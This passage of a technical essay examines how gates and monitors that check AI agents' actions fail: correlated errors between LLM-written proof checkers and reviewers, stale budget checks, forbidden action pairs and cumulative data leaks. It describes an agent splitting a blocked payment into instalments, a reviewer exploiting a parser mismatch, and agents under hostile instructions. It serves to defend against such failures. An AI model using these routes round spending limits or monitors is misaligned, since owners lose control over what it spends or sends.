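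Suppose that checkers fail 10% of the time on a difficult 1% of false proofs and never on the rest. The mean failure rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The probability that two checkers both fail is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, a hundred times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. If the first checker has failed, the proof must be a difficult one, so the second checker's chance of failing is 10% rather than 0.1%.

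| Checkers that must all accept | False proofs accepted, if independent | False proofs accepted, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Each extra checker cuts the risk to a tenth of what it was, instead of a thousandth. In an example that assumed how difficulty varies across inputs, Eckhardt and Lee needed 17 versions of a program to bring a majority vote below one failure in a billion, while five would be enough if the versions failed independently. They also showed that adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on any input where most programs would fail. A gate that requires every checker to accept doesn't have this problem, since another checker can never cause it to accept more false proofs.

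The formula describes average use, but an attacker chooses which proofs to send. In the example, an attacker who knows which ones are difficult can send only those, and on average one in a hundred will get past both checkers.

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both checkers from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller later extended it to teams that work by different methods. If proofs have difficulty θ_A for one kind of team and θ_B for the other, the same steps give:

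P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is large when both kinds of team find the same proofs hard. It is negative when the proofs that are hard for one kind are easy for the other, and the two checkers then fail together less often than independent checkers would. This is the best argument for deliberately building the second checker differently, rather than just having someone else build it.

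### Whether AI programmers make more varied mistakes

Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of the same program, and AI has largely removed it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was using the circle through three points where the task needed the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs by several companies' models.

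Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, but that figure overstates the benefit of voting. By simple counting, 10,296 of these trios contain at least two of the 27 perfect programs, which would outvote any third. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting eliminated most of one bad program's failures but not the failures that programs shared.

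*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with 12 models and 224 programming problems, in which voting achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure fell below 30%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases that an attacker would try, such as inputs of the maximum size.

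Using more capable models may not make a second checker's failures more independent of the first's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. The evidence in *Correlated Errors* came largely from multiple-choice questions, so it may not apply to programs such as checkers.

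Diversity also competes with accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of language models judge the same claims. For two particular judges with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that model family is a poor basis for choosing a second judge, because each model's own error rate matters more.

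That advice suits judges that are often wrong better than it suits proof checkers. If each checker is wrong once in a thousand times, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint failure rate from one in a million to about one in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the correlation, so halving the correlation reduces it about as much as halving both error rates.

### Paired checkers from one family of models

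*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a project that applied this remedy systematically. Anyone can test an attack that a solver reports, but a report that no attack exists gives them nothing to test. Philipp therefore required the solver to supply a step-by-step justification, called a certificate, and had AI agents write two checkers for nearly every certificate format. One checker comes from the proof assistant Isabelle, and the other is a faster Rust program that the agents proved correct with a tool called Verus. A human reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

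The main test covered 3,726 solver queries from 20 small software packages. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them. The other 16 involved a type of number that only one checker could handle, and that checker accepted them all. This 100% coverage is weak evidence about other people's software, because the packages were the project's own examples and the checkers themselves.

The project's version of Verus has three known bugs that let it accept false statements. The Isabelle checker doesn't depend on Verus, so a bug in Verus would not be enough to get a false certificate past both checkers.

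The most serious failure occurred between two programs that did different jobs. A validator confirmed that each query matched the one Verus was supposed to produce, and the checkers then confirmed the answer to that query. Before Philipp's project adopted the definitions behind the validator, separate AI agents reviewed them six times. The definitions failed four of the six reviews, although the validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer wrote a text with an unusual symbol that the validator's reader and the checker's parser split differently. Each program accepted its own reading, and together they certified a false claim.

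Very small differences in how a checker reads its input can make it accept a false proof. Philipp found that drat-trim, an established checker outside the project, did so because it read 010 as 8, treating the leading zero as a marker for base eight.

To repair the validator, the agents made its reader split text by the same rules as the checker's parser. They then compared the two on two million randomly generated or altered inputs and found no disagreements. Although the repair made the programs more alike, it is consistent with the case for diversity. Diversity helps when two programs answer the same question, but a program that starts from another's answer has to read the text exactly as the other does.

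Philipp acknowledges that all the agents used models from one family, and almost all used the same model. They worked without seeing each other's output, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with students had shown that this does not make errors independent. Isabelle and Verus limit shared errors in the proofs, but nothing comparable protects the specifications, the parsers or the reviews. The agents that wrote the Rust checkers also read the Isabelle definitions, and they modelled one parser on its Isabelle counterpart, much as lean4lean's author had copied part of Lean's kernel. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one checker in each pair. The coding experiments suggest this would help, but only partly.

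### Three reviewers and an open problem

Where no proof checker is available, AI systems sometimes have to review each other's informal proofs. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes such a system, built to work on an open problem about how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reviewed every finished attempt, and the system would announce a solution only if all three approved.

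Twelve attempts reached the reviewers. Google's Gemini approved three of them, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete", but OpenAI's GPT rejected all three. A system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. Those announcements would probably have been false, though no expert has examined the attempts to confirm this.

Xu and colleagues credit the disagreement rather than the strict rule, because a majority vote would also have blocked all three. Twelve reviews on one problem are too few to estimate how much a second model helps. Gemini also wrote ten of the twelve attempts, so the lesson may be less about diversity than about not letting a model judge its own work.

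In ten of the twelve reviews, Anthropic's Claude returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system recorded as a rejection. Because approval had to be unanimous, even a perfect proof would have failed those reviews, and the operators saw only what looked like ordinary rejections. A gate should therefore record "no verdict" separately from "rejected" and alert somebody when missing verdicts are frequent.

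### One validator and millions of computers

A common-mode failure can crash millions of computers at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The incident did not involve formal proof. The file had passed CrowdStrike's Content Validator, an ordinary program that checks such files before release.

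CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to a mismatch between the validator, which checked the file's rules as if they had 21 values to test, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had not tested the last value, so the mismatch did no harm for months. The new file did test it, and the software read beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often needed repair by hand.

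A second validator might well have made the same mistake. The definition of the file type listed 21 values, so another team working from it would have had no reason to expect 20. Loading the new file on an ordinary computer would have revealed the fault immediately, because that test does not depend on the definition. A second check's independence therefore depends on where its information comes from as well as who wrote it.

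### Releasing a checker in stages

CrowdStrike already released new software versions in stages, but it sent configuration files to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attacks. It has since started releasing those files in stages too. If the July file had first gone to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staged rollout works well for crashes because everybody notices them. A checker that accepts a false proof gives no sign that anything is wrong, and an attacker who has found the bug can wait until the new version is in use everywhere. A better first stage for a proof checker is to run the new version beside the old one, let only the old one make decisions, and investigate every proof on which they differ. This can expose a bug introduced in the new version, but not one that both versions share.

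Slow releases also delay repairs. The copy of nanoda that accepted the false Collatz proof was only a week out of date. An operator who needs an urgent fix but doesn't yet trust the new version can require both versions to accept each proof. The fix then takes effect immediately, and if a new bug makes the new version accept a false proof, the gate still blocks it unless the old version accepts it too. However, the gate will also block any legitimate action whose proof either version wrongly rejects.

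### Stopping or proceeding when checkers disagree

When two programs disagree, engineers have usually made the system stop if stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, because the crew could still land safely without it. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs gave different results.

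An invented example shows the drawbacks of each rule. Suppose a gate receives 10,000 forbidden actions and 10,000 legitimate ones. Each of its two checkers wrongly accepts 10 forbidden actions, including one that both accept. Each checker also fails to accept 100 legitimate actions, because of errors or missing verdicts, including 20 that both fail to accept.

| Rule | Forbidden actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked | Cases for a person to decide |
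|---|---|---|---|
| Use one checker | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Both must accept | 1 | 180 | 0 |
| Either may accept | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| A person settles disagreements | 1 | 20 | 178 |

If the person always decides correctly, the last rule has the fewest errors of both kinds, and the person reviews only 178 of the 20,000 actions. The rule doesn't catch the forbidden action that both checkers accept, because nobody reviews it. Attackers can also exploit the rule by submitting many proofs that make the checkers disagree, until the reviewers fall behind or start approving cases without much thought.

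When the checkers disagree, the right default depends on which mistake is reversible. If only one checker has accepted, the travel agency's agent could still make a hotel booking that it can cancel for free, but it should not send the family's passport until both have accepted. Some systems, such as Aave, have no safe way to stop, so their designers need to choose a fallback in advance, such as allowing only small liquidations until somebody resolves the disagreement.

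## Permitted agent actions that add up to a forbidden result

A gate whose checkers never made a mistake could still approve each action in a series that its owner would have refused as a whole. This can happen even when one company owns the gate, the money and all the agents.

### A limit on each payment

Suppose that a company lets its purchasing agent pay up to 500 euros at a time without asking anybody. The managers expect it to spend about 2,000 euros a month. For every payment p, the agent must prove:

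amount(p) ≤ 500

The agent tries to buy equipment for 4,800 euros, and the gate blocks the payment. It then arranges to pay in ten instalments of 480 euros and proves that each is within the 500-euro limit. All ten proofs are valid, but together they establish only that n payments total at most 500 × n euros, and the rule doesn't limit n. An agent doesn't have to be hostile to do this. After receiving an error message, an agent will often try another way, and instalments are an obvious one.

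A rule about the total closes the gap:

spent this month + amount(p) ≤ 2,000

The first four instalments pass, bringing spending to 1,920 euros, and the fifth fails. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls a rule *stateless* if its result depends only on the request, as with the 500-euro limit. The result of a *stateful policy* also depends on what has already happened, as with the monthly total. The travel contract's 2,000-euro cap is stateful because it covers the whole trip.

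A stateful policy can still fail if it adds up spending in the wrong way. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The protocol limits each payment, as well as total spending over the past 24 hours, the past seven days and the calendar month. The seven-day limit is useful because a calendar-month limit alone would let an agent spend the full amount on 31 March and again on 1 April. But the protocol keeps a separate total for each currency on each blockchain and never converts between them. If the owner sets a daily limit of 1,000 digital dollars on each of three blockchains, the agent can spend 3,000 dollars a day. The protocol also approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so a generous policy that somebody forgot to cancel overrides a stricter new one.

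### Two requests and one remaining budget

Even a rule that counts the right total can fail if two requests arrive together. In Peng's example, a team may spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's.

| Step | What happens | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate checks Alice's transfer: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, so it is allowed | 9 |
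| 2 | The gate checks Bob's transfer: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, so it is allowed | 9 |
| 3 | Alice's transfer goes through | 10 |
| 4 | Bob's transfer goes through | 11 |

Both checks were correct for the figure they used. The premise "the team has spent 9 credits" was true when the gate approved Bob's transfer but no longer true when his money moved. Peng calls this *stale authorization*. A database that only prevents two programs from changing the same account at once would not detect the problem, because the transfers use different accounts.

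The overspending grows with the number of requests. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A program that checked the budget and then paid let through 79.4 transfers on average. Another program, which passed the running total to AWS's rule language, Cedar, let through 80.8. Cedar evaluated every request correctly based on the total it received, but that total could change before the payment. The test did not involve AWS's gateway.

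### Reserving the money first

The remedy is to check the budget and set the money aside in one indivisible step. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that this is enough. A ledger records what the agents have reserved and what they have actually spent, and for a task with budget B it maintains:

reserved + spent ≤ B

1. The inequality holds at the start, when both amounts are zero.
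2. The ledger grants a reservation only if the inequality will still hold afterwards, and it handles no other request in between.
3. When a payment goes through, its amount moves from "reserved" to "spent", so the sum stays the same.

Spending on the task therefore never exceeds B, no matter how many sub-agents share the work or when their requests arrive. In the example, Alice's reservation brings the sum to 10, so the ledger rejects Bob's. Each payment also has an identifier, so an agent that retries after a lost reply does not pay twice. If it is unclear whether a payment went through, the ledger counts it as spent until the outcome is known.

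The theorem covers only one task. If somebody splits a purchase into n tasks, each with its own budget B, the total can reach n × B. A company that allows 50 euros per task can lose 1,000 euros over 20 tasks without any task exceeding its limit. This is the instalment problem again, with tasks in place of payments. Wei and Xiong propose a pooled budget for each *principal*, the person or organisation the agents act for. The same proof then shows that all the principal's tasks together stay within the pool. Wang's protocol similarly takes sub-agents' limits out of the parent agent's remaining budget.

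Pooling makes every payment depend on one ledger, which becomes part of the trusted base. If the ledger is unreachable, the gate must block all payments or give up the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that every payment passes through the ledger and that outside services report their actions accurately. Wei and Xiong have specified this design but not measured it in operation.

### Approvals that go out of date

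The gap between the budget check and the payment is longest when a person has to approve it. A manager may approve a purchase at noon because an earlier check showed room in the budget, even though another agent used up that room at eleven. Peng's prototype, MasuGate, handles this delay the same way it handles simultaneous requests.

The operator of a payment system first declares which shared quantities, such as "the research team's budget", each rule reads and each action changes. MasuGate then locks only those quantities from the check until the action takes effect. This is meant to make the outcome the same as if the actions had happened one at a time, in some order, with each checked against the records immediately before it. In the test with 256 transfers, MasuGate let through exactly 50.

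Peng compared several methods for handling approvals in a test where one transfer waited for a manager. While it waited, sixteen transfers from other budgets arrived, along with one competing transfer from the same budget.

| Method | The 16 unrelated transfers | The transfer awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Lock everything until the manager answers | All had to wait | Went through |
| Lock nothing, and check again after approval | All went through at once | Failed, because the rival had used the budget |
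| Reserve the money while the manager decides | All went through at once | Went through, and the rival was refused immediately |

Checking again always prevents the team from overspending, but it wastes the manager's decision. Reserving the money avoids this, but ties it up for purchases the manager may reject.

In a larger simulation, scripted agents placed 256 orders that drew on shared budgets and stock. With Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an average of 71.6 orders went through, and 12.6 of them relied on outdated decisions. With Omnigent, another agent-governance tool, 107.6 went through and 41.4 relied on outdated decisions. With MasuGate, 70.6 went through, all valid. Microsoft's toolkit has its own cost limiter, which held in every run. The violations involved team budgets and stock, which were recorded in a database the toolkit did not control.

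MasuGate's guarantee does not apply if the operator forgets to declare a quantity or an employee edits the database directly. A bigger limitation is that many outside services, such as another company's booking system, cannot take part in a locked database operation. Peng sketches a method for these services (reserve the budget, call the service, then settle the account) but leaves its design to future work.

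### When a more generous rule breaks things

Companies also change their limits, and they can easily misjudge the consequences. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. The system checks the permissions in order and counts each deletion against the first one that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover one deletion of either file.

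Under the more generous rule, an agent that deletes A uses up the first permission. No remaining permission covers B, so the agent can't finish its legitimate task of deleting both. Another agent can delete A twice, once under each permission, even though that is forbidden.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use up cannot always prevent such losses, because the system has to choose before it knows what the agent will request later. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, and the agent first asks for A. If the system uses up the first permission, a later request for B will fail, and if it uses up the second, a later request for C will fail.

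Agenra enforces such limits with a core written and verified in Lean. It deducts each permission before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. It can also certify that a rule change still allows every sequence of calls the old rules allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 rule changes to test this, and Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that did not.

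A change with such a certificate can still be unsafe. Raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserves every old workflow, but it also allows a second send that the owner may not want. The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time, so whoever deploys Agenra has to prevent the problem with Alice's and Bob's transfers separately. They also assume that the Python code translates each call correctly for the verified core.

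### What a monitor with a memory can enforce

Many rules about a series of actions have nothing to do with amounts. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which rules a gate can enforce if it watches one run of a program, remembers everything that has happened and can stop the program, but cannot see the future. It can enforce only *safety properties*. If a run breaks such a rule, there is a definite moment after which nothing can put it right:

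if run r breaks the rule, then for some i, every continuation of the first i steps of r also breaks it

A spending cap fits this description, because once the agent has overspent, the run has broken the rule whatever happens next. Schneider's example is that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", switches to "file read" when the program first reads one, and then blocks every message. Checking each step in isolation could not enforce this rule, since reading and sending are each allowed on their own.

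"Every refund request gets an answer within a week" is a safety property. Without the deadline it is not, because it is never too late to answer. Even with the deadline, a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce the rule, because stopping the agent does not produce an answer and the monitor cannot prevent time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extended the theory to events that a monitor can see but not prevent. Other researchers have studied monitors with more powers, such as those in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) that can suppress actions or insert new ones. A monitor that can insert actions could send the customer a standard reply shortly before the deadline.

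### Lists of forbidden combinations

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) uses this kind of memory to stop agents from combining permitted actions into a forbidden result. The system assigns each tool call a type, such as "read" or "send outside the company", and records which types the agent has used in the current session. The owner lists pairs of types that must not occur together. For instance, if the agent has read confidential records, the system blocks it from sending anything outside the company.

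Muruaga proves that no series of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome if two conditions hold. First, the list must be complete, meaning that for every forbidden outcome it contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. Once one action in a pair is on record, the system refuses the other. Second, the system must consider requests one at a time. Otherwise it could approve both actions in a pair together, as it did with Alice's and Bob's transfers.

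The first condition is harder to meet. In a standard set of 544 data-theft tests, the full list blocked every attempt. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The lists are short, with between three and nine pairs for each area tested, but somebody has to think of every outcome that matters. Muruaga measures a list's coverage as the share of identified outcomes that it blocks, so a list can score 100% and still miss an outcome that nobody identified. Some outcomes also need three or more steps, no two of which are suspicious together, and the owner has to list those sequences separately.

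Forbidding pairs of actions also blocks legitimate work, because many ordinary tasks require reading something and then sending a message. With the system's full set of checks, an agent under attack completed its user's task 13.9 percentage points less often than without them, or 8.6 points less often when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. The record resets each session, so an agent that reads in one session and sends in the next passes every check. Separate budgets for each task have the same weakness.

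### Asking a person to notice

A list of action types can't distinguish an email containing a harmless summary from one containing the confidential records behind it. Telling them apart requires knowing where the attachment came from, and many systems leave that judgement to a person. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people make it. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had built the file from the raw invoices. The researchers call this a *cumulative authorization failure*.

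Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six forbidden, for a total of 960 decisions. Two-thirds of the forbidden requests were cumulative, and the rest were visibly wrong. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
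| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence on their combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Part of it may be because the first two screens did not display the user's restriction, which a real user might remember setting. The researchers designed the last screen themselves. For the invoice file, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor.

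The evidence that this sentence helped is weak. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced wrongful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, there were 7 wrongful approvals out of 30 with each screen. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, and people who see a forbidden request once a month would probably be less alert.

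Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. Hossain and colleagues did better with a monitoring program that records which files each new file draws on and compares the result with the user's restriction. They tested it as an automatic gate on two small language models, running each model 120 times with hostile instructions. The gate reduced the number of runs in which a forbidden action was carried out from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the gate, each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

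The monitor's detection of cumulative violations depended mostly on its accumulated record. In a separate test, it detected 69 of 80 violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed the record. The record also has to be complete. When the tools reported only part of what they did, the monitor detected 51, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7% because the gate blocked uncertain cases.

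### Rules about runs that never happened

Some rules are out of reach of any monitor that watches one run at a time, however good its memory. Suppose that an agent negotiates with a supplier and knows the highest price its company will pay, which the supplier must not learn. The supplier asks for 1,000 euros and the agent refuses. Nothing in this exchange mentions the maximum. Whether the refusal reveals anything depends on what the agent would have said if the maximum had been different:

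- maximum of 900 euros: the agent refuses
- maximum of 1,200 euros: the agent accepts

Because the answers differ, the supplier can infer from the refusal that the maximum is probably below 1,000. Neither run breaks a rule by itself, and only comparing them reveals the leak. A monitor sees only one of the runs, because the other never takes place.

Clarkson and Schneider named such rules in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property classifies each single run as acceptable or not, while a *hyperproperty* classifies a whole system, represented by the set of all its possible runs. One example is noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs must not affect what outsiders see.

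A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as "send the supplier nothing after reading the maximum", but then the agent cannot negotiate. A proof about the program's code has an advantage here because it can compare all possible runs. However, a proof about a design may no longer hold for the finished program. Clarkson and Schneider describe a design that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are always 0 and 1, whatever the secret is. A programmer could implement this design with a program that always outputs the secret bit. The design allows each of those outputs, but the program reveals the secret every time. Properties of single runs do not have this problem, which is why Moon and Varshney could prove their file-access policy for a simplified model and carry the proof over to a more detailed one.

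### Privacy loss, which has an exact sum

An agent cannot use its maximum price without revealing something about it. A rule about secrets therefore often has to allow small leaks and limit their total. *Differential privacy* provides an exact way to do this for statistics about people.

Suppose that an agent answers questions about a salary database and adds random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two versions of the database that differ only in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible answers. The answering method M is ε-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S:

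Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and better privacy. Like noninterference, this condition compares what happened with what would have happened on different data.

The rule for repeated answers is called basic composition. If the answers have privacy losses ε₁, ε₂, …, εₙ, and each uses fresh noise, then all of them together have a loss of at most:

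ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

If one answer can shift the probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and a second by at most e^ε₂, the two together can shift them by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This holds even if the person asking chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

In this example, each answer has a limit of ε = 0.1. A colleague knows everyone's salary except Ana's and thinks she is equally likely to earn 2,400 or 3,600 euros a month. The table shows how confident the colleague could become in the correct figure after seeing the answers.

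| Answers | Total privacy loss | Greatest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

Over ten answers, the odds can rise from 1:1 to at most e¹:1, or about 2.72:1, which is a probability of 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73.1%. These are upper limits, and more refined rules give lower totals for large numbers of answers. But a limit of 0.1 per answer protects Ana no better than a limit of 500 euros per payment protected the company. With a total budget of 1, the gate would allow ten such answers and block the eleventh.

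This works because it divides the task in two. Someone proves in advance that each method of answering has a certain ε, and that proof covers the comparison between runs, which no monitor can make. The gate then only has to keep a running total, which is a safety property, and Wei and Xiong's reservation scheme would protect it from simultaneous questions.

Privacy losses add up because each ε limits a ratio of probabilities to at most e^ε, and when these limits multiply, their exponents add. Each limit holds whatever the observer already knows, including all earlier answers, so no combination of answers can reveal more than the sum of the ε values allows.

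Other harms have no such ceiling. Reading a confidential file may do no harm, and neither may sending an email to an outsider, but the two together can cause great harm. So Muruaga needs a list of combinations and cannot just score each action and cap the total. Even with money, only the amounts add up, not the damage. A payment that empties the company's account does more damage than an identical payment made the day before, so a spending cap limits the euros lost but not the consequences.

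A privacy budget fails in the same way as a per-task budget if its owner keeps renewing it. A database that allows a privacy loss of 1 every month may allow 12 over a year, which does not meaningfully protect a salary that stays the same. Several organisations may also hold Ana's salary, each with its own budget and no knowledge of what the others have revealed.

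## Permitted decisions by many separate agents

A company can have all its agents use one ledger, but Ana's four lenders don't share one. Each lender's file shows one correctly approved loan but not her total debt, so an auditor could check every proof at every lender and find nothing wrong.

### What each proof assumes about the others

A proof about one part of a system nearly always takes something for granted about the rest. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method that *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, makes engineers write that assumption down. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the usual notation:

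⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

In words, if the surroundings of component M satisfy assumption A, then the system satisfies property P. To prove P for two components together, an engineer needs two proofs:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: with M₁ in place, P holds as long as everything around M₁ satisfies A.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ satisfies A without assuming anything.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for communicating programs, this rule never leads to a false conclusion. The first proof is valid on its own, so it is easy to leave out the second. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent guarantees to keep refunds within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. If another organisation runs that service, the agent's owner can supply only the first proof.

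In an invented example, ten companies on an industrial estate share a power line that can carry 1,000 kilowatts. Each company has an AI agent that schedules its machines and vehicle chargers, and the agent is proven never to let the company draw more than 150 kilowatts. One night the price of electricity drops, and all ten agents start charging vehicles, bringing each company's draw to 140 kilowatts. Every company is within its limit, but their combined draw of 1,400 kilowatts is more than the line can carry.

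| Limit for each company | What one company must assume about the others' total | What the others have proved | Is the line proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kW, ten companies | At most 850 kW | At most 1,350 kW | No |
| 100 kW, ten companies | At most 900 kW | At most 900 kW | Yes |
| 100 kW, eleven companies | At most 900 kW | At most 1,000 kW | No |

For limits L₁ to Lₙ and a capacity C, the separate proofs protect the line only if:

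L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ C

Limits of 100 kilowatts each keep the line safe for ten companies, though they waste capacity whenever some companies are idle. When an eleventh company moves in, the ten existing proofs about individual limits remain valid, but together they no longer guarantee that the line is safe, and no company's own meter would show the problem.

Agents can also rely on each other's promises. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations while it meets its own. This apparently circular reasoning can work for safety rules, because if every agent has complied so far, and each agent's proof shows that it will then comply at the next step, no agent can be the first to break the rules. But every agent needs such a proof, and one newcomer without it is enough to undermine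 the assumptions of all the others.

Ciliberto and colleagues treat a single agent under a single contract, and leave several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of this kind is from finance. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate shares and futures, released their joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) describes these steps:

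1. At 2:32 pm, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce it, and the price fell by about 3%.
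3. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
4. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the program kept selling until about 2:51.

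This sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same fund company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time.

A simplified model shows why following volume is risky. Let b be the ordinary volume per minute, sₜ the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, and k the number of times each of those contracts changes hands in that minute. Then:

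sₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (b + k × sₜ)

Suppose b is 20,000, an invented figure. The program's sales then settle at about 1,980 contracts a minute if each contract changes hands once, and at 18,000 if each changes hands ten times. If k exceeds about 11, sales grow without limit, because each contract sold causes the program to sell more than one contract in the next minute.

The case involved no formal proof, but it matters for proofs because the program did what its owner had set it to do, and a gate that checked each order against the 9% rule would not have stopped it. The rule was safe only on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of willing buyers. The high-frequency traders made that assumption false while following their usual practice of avoiding holding more than three to four thousand contracts between them.

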